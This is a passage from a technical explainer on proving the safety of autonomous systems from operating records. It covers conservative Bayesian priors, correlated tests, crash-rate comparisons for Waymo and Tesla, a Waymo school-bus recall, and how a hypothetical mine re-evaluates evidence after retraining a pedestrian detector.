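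Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with this one belief. A sceptic who wants the lowest possible final confidence in the target would put all the probability at two rates. The 80 per cent goes at exactly one per ten million hours, the highest rate that the engineers' belief allows, because a clean log supports lower rates more strongly. The remaining 20 per cent goes just above one per million hours, because any lower rate would meet the target and a clean log would count more heavily against any higher one.

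Zhao and colleagues prove that no other distribution gives a lower result. They first show that for any prior, there is one with a single point in each of the three ranges that gives the same final confidence. Emptying the middle range then always lowers the confidence, and moving the two remaining points to their worst positions lowers it to its minimum.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and p the rate to be claimed. For a record with no failures, the lowest possible confidence is

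confidence = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

For the trucks, the favourable term is 0.8 × e^(−0.12) = 0.710 and the unfavourable one is 0.2 × e^(−1.2) = 0.060. The confidence is 0.710/0.770, or about 92 per cent. Another assessor with the same 80 per cent belief could have assigned that probability to a rate of one failure per 100 million hours and the other 20 per cent to ten failures per million hours. That assessor would now be practically certain that the trucks meet the target, but only because of assumed rates that no evidence supports.

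The calculation is simpler in terms of odds. The odds in favour of the target are initially 80 to 20, or 4, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19. A clean record of T hours multiplies the odds by e^((p − ε)T), so the mine needs T = ln(19/4) / 0.0000009, or about 1.73 million hours. That is less than two years beyond the four that the original detector completed, whereas the classical calculation requires another six.

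How much the mine gains depends on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence in one failure per ten million hours | Confidence in the target after 1.2 million clean hours | Clean hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 75% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 92% | 1.73 million |
| 90% | 96% | 0.83 million |

If prior confidence is below about 56 per cent, the mine would need more than the classical 3.0 million hours. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. They also consider less demanding uses, such as robots that inspect offshore rigs. Given 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate ten times better, supporting a claim of one failure per thousand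 miles may take fewer than a thousand miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the classical method.

With this method, no clean record, however long, can support a rate better than one failure per ten million hours, because the sceptic puts all of the favourable probability at that rate and none below it. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that this is more pessimistic than most real experts would be after long successful operation. An expert could get past the limit by stating a second belief about a still lower rate, but people are poor at estimating such small probabilities. The limit also disappears if the expert gives some probability to the software having no faults at all. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but not for a neural network that has to recognise people in dust.

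The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Bishop and colleagues look for the highest probability of failure on the next demand, averaged over the expert's uncertainty. Their expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on at most 0.0005 of demands. Before any operation, this supports only a bound of about 0.0105 on the probability that the next demand fails. After 50 clean demands, the bound falls to 0.000573. The worst prior now places the expert's remaining 1 per cent of doubt at a failure rate of about one in 50 demands, which is high enough to raise the average but low enough that the system could plausibly have completed 50 demands without failing.

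A worst-case prior derived for one claim may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for the claim that a system will handle a stated number of future demands without failing. They allow the assessor to state any number of beliefs about the failure probability. As the assessor adds detail, the conservative result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference. They also stress that the few isolated points in a worst-case prior represent the most pessimistic reading the stated beliefs allow, not what the assessor believes.

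### Where the prior confidence comes from

The drop from 275 to 69 million miles depends on the company's prior. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90 per cent sure that they are no worse. The 69 million miles raise that figure from 90 to 95 per cent. At the mine, four years of clean operation raise the confidence from 80 to 92 per cent, and the other evidence has to support the initial 80 per cent.

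The prior has to come from somewhere other than the operating record, or the mine would be counting the same hours twice. This is easy to do by accident, because an engineer who is asked for a prior in the fourth year has already heard that the trucks have never hurt anyone and cannot easily forget it. The mine should write down the prior and the reasons for it before the first shift. If it did not, it could ask people who have seen the design documents and test results but not the log.

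Zhao and colleagues would base much of the prior on a safety subsystem that contains no machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The mine's stopping system may qualify. But the prior covers the whole truck, and verifying that the brakes respond correctly to a sensor signal does not show how often the sensor will miss a person the detector also missed.

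A good record with earlier designs would not be enough either. If all n earlier designs were successes, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the confidence justified in the next one, so three successes justify 80 per cent confidence and eight justify 90 per cent. For the mine, a success is an earlier truck with at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Establishing this for a single design by the classical method takes 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or a century of operation for a fleet of this size. The manufacturer is therefore very unlikely to know whether it has built three such designs, even if it has.

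That leaves expert judgement, supported by analysis, simulation and track tests. Zhao and colleagues regard the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars as unsolved. The mine's target is less extreme, and a prior of 80 per cent may be defensible for trucks at 40 kilometres an hour on a private road. But a reviewer who thinks 50 per cent is more accurate will calculate 75 per cent confidence from the same log, and neither prior can be shown to be right from the log. The safety case should therefore present the result for a range of priors.

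### What one failure does to the result

Conservative Bayesian inference gives favourable results for a clean record if the prior is strong, but much less favourable ones after a failure. The sceptic can then argue that an excellent truck would be very unlikely to have failed, and so moves the 80 per cent from the top of its permitted range of failure rates to the bottom. The engineers therefore have to set a lower limit on the failure rate, as with the safety monitor's log.

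Suppose the engineers accept that no truck can have a dangerous failure rate below one per billion hours. With one failure in 1.2 million hours, the lowest confidence in the target falls from 92 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The mine would need about 8.5 million hours in total, with no further failures, to reach 95 per cent. If the engineers set the floor at one per hundred million hours instead, the confidence after the failure is 12 per cent and the total needed is 6.2 million hours. Both totals exceed the 4.7 million hours required by the classical calculation.

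The road-vehicle figures show the same reversal. To support a bound of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles with one fatality in the record, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference with a prior spread evenly over all probabilities requires 1.15 billion. They justify the extra miles on public safety grounds, since the evenly spread prior includes optimistic assumptions that nobody has defended. That is fair, but their figure depends heavily on a floor of one fatal event per 10¹⁵ miles, which they introduce as an illustration. The floor has no effect on the result until the first failure, so few people are likely to examine it closely before then. The mine should choose and justify its floor before any failure is recorded.

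### A failure rate that changes

All of these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but in a real mine the rate would vary as cameras get scratched, roads wear and the rains come. If failures remain independent, the chance of a clean log depends only on the average rate over the logged hours, so the classical bound still applies to that average. The trucks' bound of 2.5 per million hours is therefore a limit on their average rate over those hours.

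The average may not hold for a particular period. If the engineers suspect that the trucks were becoming less reliable, only the latest hours are good evidence of their latest condition. The 300,000 accident-free hours of the fourth year alone support a bound of 10 accidents per million hours. If a tenth of the hours in the log were in heavy rain, those hours support a bound of 25 per million for heavy rain.

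Software updates during the record are a more serious difficulty. Zhao and colleagues partly defend assuming a constant failure rate even then, because a separate safety subsystem might make the whole vehicle so much more reliable than its learned part that changes to that part hardly affect the vehicle's failure rate. They call this only a first approximation, because an update changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch. The mine cannot rely on this defence, since its stopping system may be less effective against the retrained detector's mistakes. Pooling the hours before and after the update would hide any such difference, and combining them properly requires a calculation with two failure rates.

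### Clean runs that prove less than they seem to

The assumption that cycles are independent is stronger than the assumption of a constant rate, and harder to check. A truck does not meet conditions at random. If dust causes detector errors at one bend, it may do so on every pass until the wind drops, and in all fifty trucks, since they run the same network. Successes cluster too, because in a quiet month with good light the fleet can complete 50,000 cycles under much the same easy conditions.

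Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what happens if the assessor is not quite sure that demands are independent. The two unknowns in their model are x, the probability of failure on a demand, and λ, the probability of failure on a demand that immediately follows a failure. Demands are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is greater than x, which means that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes.

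In the extreme case where λ equals 1, every demand has the same outcome as the one before, so the system either always fails or never fails. The chance of a clean run is then 1 − x, however long the run is. A system with a failure probability of one in ten thousand would have a 99.99 per cent chance of a clean record after ten demands and the same chance after ten million, so the extra demands would provide no evidence.

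A log can realistically stay clean whatever the system's failure rate, either because all the demands so far were easy or because the people and machines that are supposed to notice failures are missing them. An assessor who gives any probability to such explanations has to compare them with the explanation that the system is reliable. A long clean run is strong evidence against the hypothesis that demands are independent and the failure rate is high, but not against an explanation that predicts a clean log of any length.

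For this reason the confidence can eventually fall. Salako and Zhao tried three different priors for the failure probability, each with a 5 per cent belief in positive correlation. At first the results were close to those under independence. As the clean demands accumulated, the conservative confidence peaked and then fell towards zero, while the confidence under independence kept rising towards certainty. Negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference.

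Even slight doubt about independence can greatly weaken the bound that a clean record supports. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method that requires only a few stated beliefs from the assessor instead of a complete prior for the failure probability. One of its examples has 100,000 clean executions and a prior belief in a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁵. If the executions are assumed independent, the 99% bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of just 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

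Their formula is easy to apply to the trucks. Let φ be the prior probability of positive correlation. The sceptic takes φ out of the unfavourable 20 per cent and assigns it to the explanation that predicts a clean log of any length:

confidence = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−pT) + φ)

The last φ should strictly be multiplied by one minus the target failure probability per cycle, which is so close to 1 that it makes no difference. Since this term does not shrink as T grows, it eventually outweighs the others. With the mine's 80 per cent prior, the results are:

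| Prior probability of positive correlation | Confidence after 1.2 million clean hours | Clean hours needed for 95% | Highest confidence attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 1.73 million | Approaches 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 2.06 million | 97.7%, at 5.1 million hours |
| 5% | 88% | No number is enough | 91.2%, at 3.3 million hours |

The eventual decline matters little in practice to the mine. With a 1 per cent doubt, it begins after 17 years of operation, and confidence falls back below 95 per cent after 48. It also arises partly because the engineers said nothing about rates better than one per ten million hours, and a much lower rate would explain a very long clean run. The ceiling on the confidence matters far more. If the prior probability of positive correlation is above about 2.5 per cent, no amount of clean operation will get the mine to 95 per cent confidence, and it has to reduce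 the doubt by other means. The dummies on the haul road help with doubts about the log, and the recorded encounters and conditions show whether the demands were all easy.

A few failures can also help. If one demand has failed and others have succeeded, the outcomes cannot be perfectly correlated, which rules out the explanation that kept confidence low. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty as the system runs without further failures, though this takes a great deal of operation, and even more if the failures were consecutive. But if the failures are isolated and the prior belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the belief in a very reliable system, confidence stays at zero.

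Software that might be free of faults is an exception to the decline. In Salako and Zhao's example of a reactor protection system, the assessor is 70 per cent sure that there are no faults, and failure-free operation never lowers the assessor's confidence. It also never raises that confidence to certainty, because a perfect system and a test that cannot reveal failures would produce the same clean log.

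The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that each outcome depends directly only on the one before and that the strength of the correlation stays the same. If a dry season made the detector unreliable for the same three months every year, the calculation would need a more elaborate model.

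## Comparing the record with a base rate

A bound of 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours is hard to judge on its own. The mine's managers will want to know whether people driving the same trucks would have done worse. For that they need a base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a comparison group, such as human operators or an earlier software release. The choice of group can change the answer completely, and finding one that did the same work in the same conditions, with accidents counted in the same way, takes much longer than the calculation.

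### The trucks against human drivers

Suppose human-driven trucks at similar mines have 3 injury collisions per million hours, and treat that rate as exact. Driverless trucks with the same rate would have, on average, 3.6 collisions in the original detector's 1.2 million hours. Their chance of having none, as in this record, would be only e^(−3.6), or about 3 per cent.

But the rate of 3 is an average over different roads. Human drivers might spend half their hours on wide, level roads, where they have 1 injury collision per million hours, and half on steep ramps, where they have 5. If the mine sent its driverless trucks only to the level roads, the right base rate is 1. Human drivers working the same hours on those roads would be expected to have 1.2 injury collisions, and would have a 30 per cent chance of having none.

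| Base rate, per million hours | Original detector: expected collisions | Chance of none | Retrained detector: expected collisions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (all roads) | 3.6 | 3% | 0.225 | 80% |
| 1 (easier roads) | 1.2 | 30% | 0.075 | 93% |

The comparison shows almost nothing about the retrained detector with either base rate. Even at the higher rate, trucks as dangerous as human-driven ones would have an 80 per cent chance of running for 75,000 hours without an injury collision. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the fleet would have to run for a million hours without an injury collision, which would take more than three years, or ten years at the lower rate.

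Comparing different periods can mislead in the same way as comparing different roads. If the mine fenced off its haul roads when the driverless trucks arrived, the effect of the fence would be wrongly attributed to the trucks in a comparison with earlier years. Human-driven trucks on the same roads in the same years make a better comparison group, if the mine still has any.

A closely matched group is usually small, so its rate is uncertain too. Suppose the rate of 3 collisions per million hours comes from six collisions in 2 million hours of human driving. If both groups have the same true rate, each collision had a 62.5 per cent chance (2.0/3.2) of falling in the human drivers' hours. The chance that all six did is 0.625⁶, or about 6 per cent, which is twice the figure for an exact rate. Using a national average would remove most of this uncertainty, but it would include mines very different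 from this one.

### Counting the same events

The figure from the mine's log is for dangerous failures, but the base rate is for injury collisions. Before comparing them, the engineers have to go back to the log and count injury collisions, including any that the detector had no part in, such as a truck sliding off a wet ramp into a parked vehicle.

Some of the human drivers' collisions may have injured only the driver, which cannot happen with a driverless truck because its cab is empty. If these were a third of the 3 collisions per million hours, leaving them out would lower the base rate to 2 and raise the chance of a clean record from 3 to 9 per cent. Whether to leave them out depends on the purpose of the comparison. An empty cab reduces injuries, which matters to a manager who wants fewer of them, but it is no evidence that the detector detects people as well as a driver does.

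Differences in reporting can be just as large. For US roads, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, cites an official estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises the rate for human drivers by 47 per cent. The rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash involving one of its own vehicles, so it should compare its record with the 3.3 figure. If it used 1.9, a fleet of average cars would seem nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as average.

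Most public data on automated vehicles in the US comes from the Standing General Order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Since 2021 the order has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or within 30 seconds after it stops. The reports include very minor contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, in 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

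Comparing a fleet's crash reports with human figures that were collected differently can make the fleet look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average American driver. The robotaxis may well be worse than human drivers, but some of the fourfold gap could come from bumps that a human driver would not have reported.

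The order also does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drove, so an outsider cannot calculate a crash rate from the crash reports alone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, which does not show how often the vehicles crash. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they note that NHTSA had described the order as an early warning of defects and not as a basis for comparing companies, which they consider an admission of the problem.

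### Which human drivers?

Even after matching roads and events, a company has to decide which drivers to compare its vehicles with. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. An automated vehicle that only matches the average therefore crashes more often than a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of all drivers in the areas where it operates, because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It has also compared its software with a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road, but there is no crash rate for real drivers in that state because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers is too limited for a comparison across many kinds of crash.

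*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a narrower comparison group, human-driven Uber trips in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers over about a million miles. The cars of Cruise, a rival company, crashed significantly more often than the Uber drivers over about three-quarters of a million miles. Both fleets were driverless and operated in the same city, so a good record for one company's vehicles is poor evidence about another's.

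The age of the comparison vehicles made little difference in Waymo's insurance record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises data from 25.3 million Waymo miles, which had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles.

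### Waymo's record

Waymo has the best record available for this kind of comparison. Its researchers published peer-reviewed studies covering 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million, and the company updates the results on a public page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

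Waymo counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Within each county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It applies the 32 per cent correction for unreported crashes only to the category of crashes with any reported injury, because it has no comparable estimate for the other categories.

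The base rate varies greatly by location. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would suit neither city. The benchmark also changes over time. Waymo gave San Francisco's rate as 7.91 in an earlier edition of the page.

The page gives percentages and differences, from which the approximate numbers of crashes follow:

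| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo plots its own 95% intervals, using exact Poisson and binomial methods. The intervals in the table use the Poisson method on Waymo's crash counts and treat the expected numbers as exact. This simplification has little effect because the human drivers' mileage is so large. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier comparison based on 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, where the interval would be nearly the same whether the human benchmark covered billions of miles or just over 100 million. The width depends almost entirely on the small number of Waymo crashes, which is why the interval is widest for serious injuries.

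These intervals allow only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark. The result for injury crashes would be reversed only if Waymo had overstated the human rate by a factor of more than five. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the expected number from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because official mileage is available only as an annual average. That could bias the comparison either way, depending on when Waymo's cars are busiest, but is very unlikely to do so by a factor of five.

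Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48 per cent, and crashes of this type make up about half of its injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed where human drivers would have had 13, but this difference is not statistically significant.

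The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has independently checked parts of this by comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 68 per cent reduction in crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. But the institute warned that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

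The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* says that anyone can download the crash data, and that a team at the newsletter Understanding AI regularly checks how Waymo classifies its crashes and has occasionally found errors. This is a reply to critics who say that the raw data is missing and that nobody has published an unbiased analysis. The complaint about raw data therefore seems weak. A better criticism is that crashes are not the only kind of harm. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such events rarely enter the federal data.

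### Many software versions in one average

The larger limitation for a safety case is that Waymo pools its miles across all its software and hardware releases. Waymo justifies this by saying that dividing the miles into smaller groups weakens the statistics, and that researchers who study other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, pool data from whole groups of manufacturers. It accepts that the pooled figures cannot show whether a new release is safe, and relies instead on a separate assessment and a safety case before each release.

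This is a sensible division, but Waymo's fleet is now large enough to test recent software more directly than the mine can. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months, or nearly 4 million a week. If a release had been on every car for two weeks, the expected number of crashes with serious injuries at the human rate would be 1.6, with a 20 per cent chance of none. Two weeks without such a crash is therefore weak evidence that the release is safer than human drivers. For crashes with any injury, the expected number is about 29 at the human rate and 5 at Waymo's usual rate, so a release as dangerous as human drivers would be obvious within two weeks.

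A smaller deterioration could still go unnoticed. Suppose Waymo raises an alarm if it sees ten or more injury crashes in a fortnight, which would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time at the usual crash rate. A release twice as dangerous as usual would fail to trigger the alarm about four times in ten. It would still be much safer than human drivers, so comparing it with them would not reveal the deterioration either.

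### Whether anyone can judge fatal crashes yet

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse but does not report them separately, because it has not driven enough miles in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant result. The miles needed also depend on how much Waymo's rate differs from the base rate, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes.

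Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million fatality-free miles in the RAND calculation, but reaching that figure would not be conclusive. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The calculation also uses a national death rate that includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's message that it was already saving lives. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, so that estimate is out of date. His objection still holds for now, because Waymo has yet to publish a comparison of death rates. The reduction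 in serious injuries is good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's crash statistics are an example of a comparison between groups that drove on different roads. From 2018 the company published the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, its system for steering, accelerating and braking under the driver's supervision. It published the same figure for Teslas that people drove themselves with only the active safety features on, such as automatic emergency braking. Over eleven quarters, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43 per cent lower.

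Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted these figures for road type. A study of Teslas in everyday use had found that 93 per cent of miles driven with Autopilot, and 30 per cent of miles driven without it, were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which he treated as freeways. A large US study of ordinary drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

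For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures work out at 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. Let f be the rate on freeways, so that the rate elsewhere is 2.01f. Then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, which gives f ≈ 22.3

In the study of ordinary drivers, 28 per cent of the miles were on freeways. With that mix, the Autopilot rate becomes

0.28f + 0.72 × 2.01f ≈ 38.6

The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already drove on a fairly typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage falls from 51 to 22 per cent in that quarter, and from 43 to 10 per cent over all eleven quarters. In two quarters of 2019, the adjusted rate is higher with Autopilot than without.

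Tesla owners are also older than the average US driver. Only 0.7 per cent were under 25, compared with 12 per cent of US licensed drivers, and the youngest drivers crash most. Adjusting for age raised the estimated crash rates by about 11 per cent. The adjustment applies to Teslas with and without Autopilot, so it matters mainly for comparisons with other drivers. Goodall could not make that comparison because Tesla's definition of a crash was not clear enough.

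His result is also rough. He took the road mix from 25 Teslas, many of them driven around Boston, and had to assume that leaving the freeway raises the crash rate as much with Autopilot as without it. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so it is used on the easier stretches. The study therefore establishes that road type alone could account for most of the difference Tesla reported, but not that Autopilot reduces crashes by 10 per cent.

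Tesla has changed its statistics since then. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, records that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories and correct some double counting. Tesla now has a safety page for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still requires the driver's attention. It explains its method there in some detail and separates highways from other roads, which answers part of the earlier criticism.

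The comparison with other US drivers is still poor. Tesla counts its own major collisions as those in which an airbag or another restraint deployed, but takes the US average from crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The senators object in their letter that the towing criterion includes many less severe crashes, and that Tesla could have used NHTSA's airbag data. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found the company's statistics were inflated by a factor of about three. Tesla claims 5.3 million miles per crash, a figure The Next Web notes is self-reported, which is about eight times the 660,000 miles Tesla gives for the US average. If the factor of three is right, the advantage is less than threefold, before adjusting for newer cars or older drivers.

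*Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) reports Tesla's own figures for Teslas driven manually with no active safety features. These cars had a major collision every 855,000 miles, a distance nearly 30 per cent longer than the US average. Comparing Tesla's driver-assistance record with that average can therefore credit the technology with a difference that it didn't cause.

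Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the most direct comparison for its system, since the same equipment records both. That is a better choice, but the driver still decides when to use the system and when to take over. Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was active at impact or in the five seconds before, whereas NHTSA's reports use a 30-second window. The senators add that Tesla's data may omit crashes violent enough to destroy the car's communication equipment. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, concludes that the figures support nothing useful. Thai (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions than with manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five European countries, again using its own data and method.

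Regulators can also get exposure wrong. In 2017 NHTSA announced that the rate of crashes that deployed airbags in Teslas had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Quality Control Systems Corporation obtained the data through a lawsuit, repeated the analysis and found that it did not support the claim (*NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, 2019). The main weakness was in the mileage before and after installation, which is needed to calculate the two crash rates.

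### A specific fault behind a good average

Waymo's cars have a function that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had been in the software for some time when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car stopped for a school bus could then wrongly register that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. US drivers must wait in that situation because children may be crossing.

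NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, sets out what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 25 September to 14 November | 12 traffic citations linked to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
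| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

None of these cases led to a collision, so they did not change Waymo's counts of injuries or airbag deployments, or its comparison with human drivers. If one of them had ended in a serious injury, Waymo's total of such crashes would have risen from three to four, against 58 expected, and the published reduction would have fallen only from 95 to 93 per cent.

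The incidents continued after the December recall, and by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 in all, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry that month. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the board found that on 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. This failure differed from the one in the recall, and correcting the software's predictions would not have prevented it.

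On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to decide whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In mid-November the query was still open, and NHTSA had not concluded that the fix had failed.

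Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer, so the rate may still have fallen. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the installation, and about 50 more passed before the query. If the cars had one incident a week before the fix and one every five weeks after it, there would be eight before and ten after, even though the rate had fallen by 80 per cent. The fleet's growing mileage and the school holidays would also change these figures. Any incident after a complete fix still needs an explanation, so NHTSA is right to ask what caused them.

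Waymo says it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Republic World, *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses*, 2026). That could be true. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus that a Waymo car did. But checking the claim would require counting how often Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same places encounter stopped school buses, and how often they pass them. Waymo mentions thousands of encounters with school buses every week, which is too vague to calculate a rate. Traffic citations also undercount violations, because many depend on a camera on the bus.

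Two other recalls in 2026 concerned similarly specific faults. According to NHTSA, one was for cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The other was for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so the construction-zone fault could not have appeared in it, however often it occurred. For this kind of reason, Koopman and Widen argue that beating the average human driver is not enough, and that a developer must also meet requirements for particular risks and avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person.

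The mine can apply this to its own log by calculating separate rates for the hazards that matter most to it. Suppose human drivers fail to give way to a person on foot once in every thousand encounters. At that rate, the original detector's roughly 2,400 encounters would include 2.4 failures on average, and the chance of none would be 9 per cent. The retrained detector has had only about 150 encounters, so a system that failed as often as human drivers would have an 86 per cent chance of no failures in that time.

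## Deciding whether the record still applies after a change

The original detector ran for 1.2 million hours, but no truck uses it any more. If the mine adds those hours to the retrained detector's 75,000, it assumes that retraining made no difference. If it counts only the 75,000, it loses four years of evidence about brakes, roads and pedestrians that the retraining did not affect. The engineers can avoid both mistakes by checking each claim in the safety case to see whether the change could have made it false.

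### A procedure for judging a change

The first step is to list every difference between the system that produced the record and the one that will now run. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, treat reliability as a function of design, production, use, maintenance and later changes. Only some of these are visible in the software, so a list made by the software team alone will miss some differences. In the simple version of their function, later changes improve reliability because engineers learn from experience. That is too optimistic for retraining, which can make a system better or worse.

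Suppose the mine's list looks like this:

| What to compare | While the record was growing | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cameras, brakes, computers | Same |
| Code | Driving software, stopping system | Same versions |
| Model weights | Original | Retrained |
| Threshold for reporting a person | Original | Raised, to reduce needless stops |
| Training data | Images from other mines | The same images plus some from this mine |
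| Operating profile | Roads, shifts, traffic, weather | Same |
| Maintenance | Lenses cleaned every shift | Same |
| Human role | Two people watch the trucks on video | One person watches |

The mine has to compare each updated system with the configuration that produced the record. If it compares each version only with the one before, ten updates can each look minor even though the resulting system has little in common with the original.

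The engineers then trace each difference to the claims that depend on it, and decide for each claim whether to keep the old evidence, discount it or discard it:

| Claim | Differences that affect it | The 1.2 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| A loaded truck stops within the calculated distance once the brakes are applied | None | Keep |
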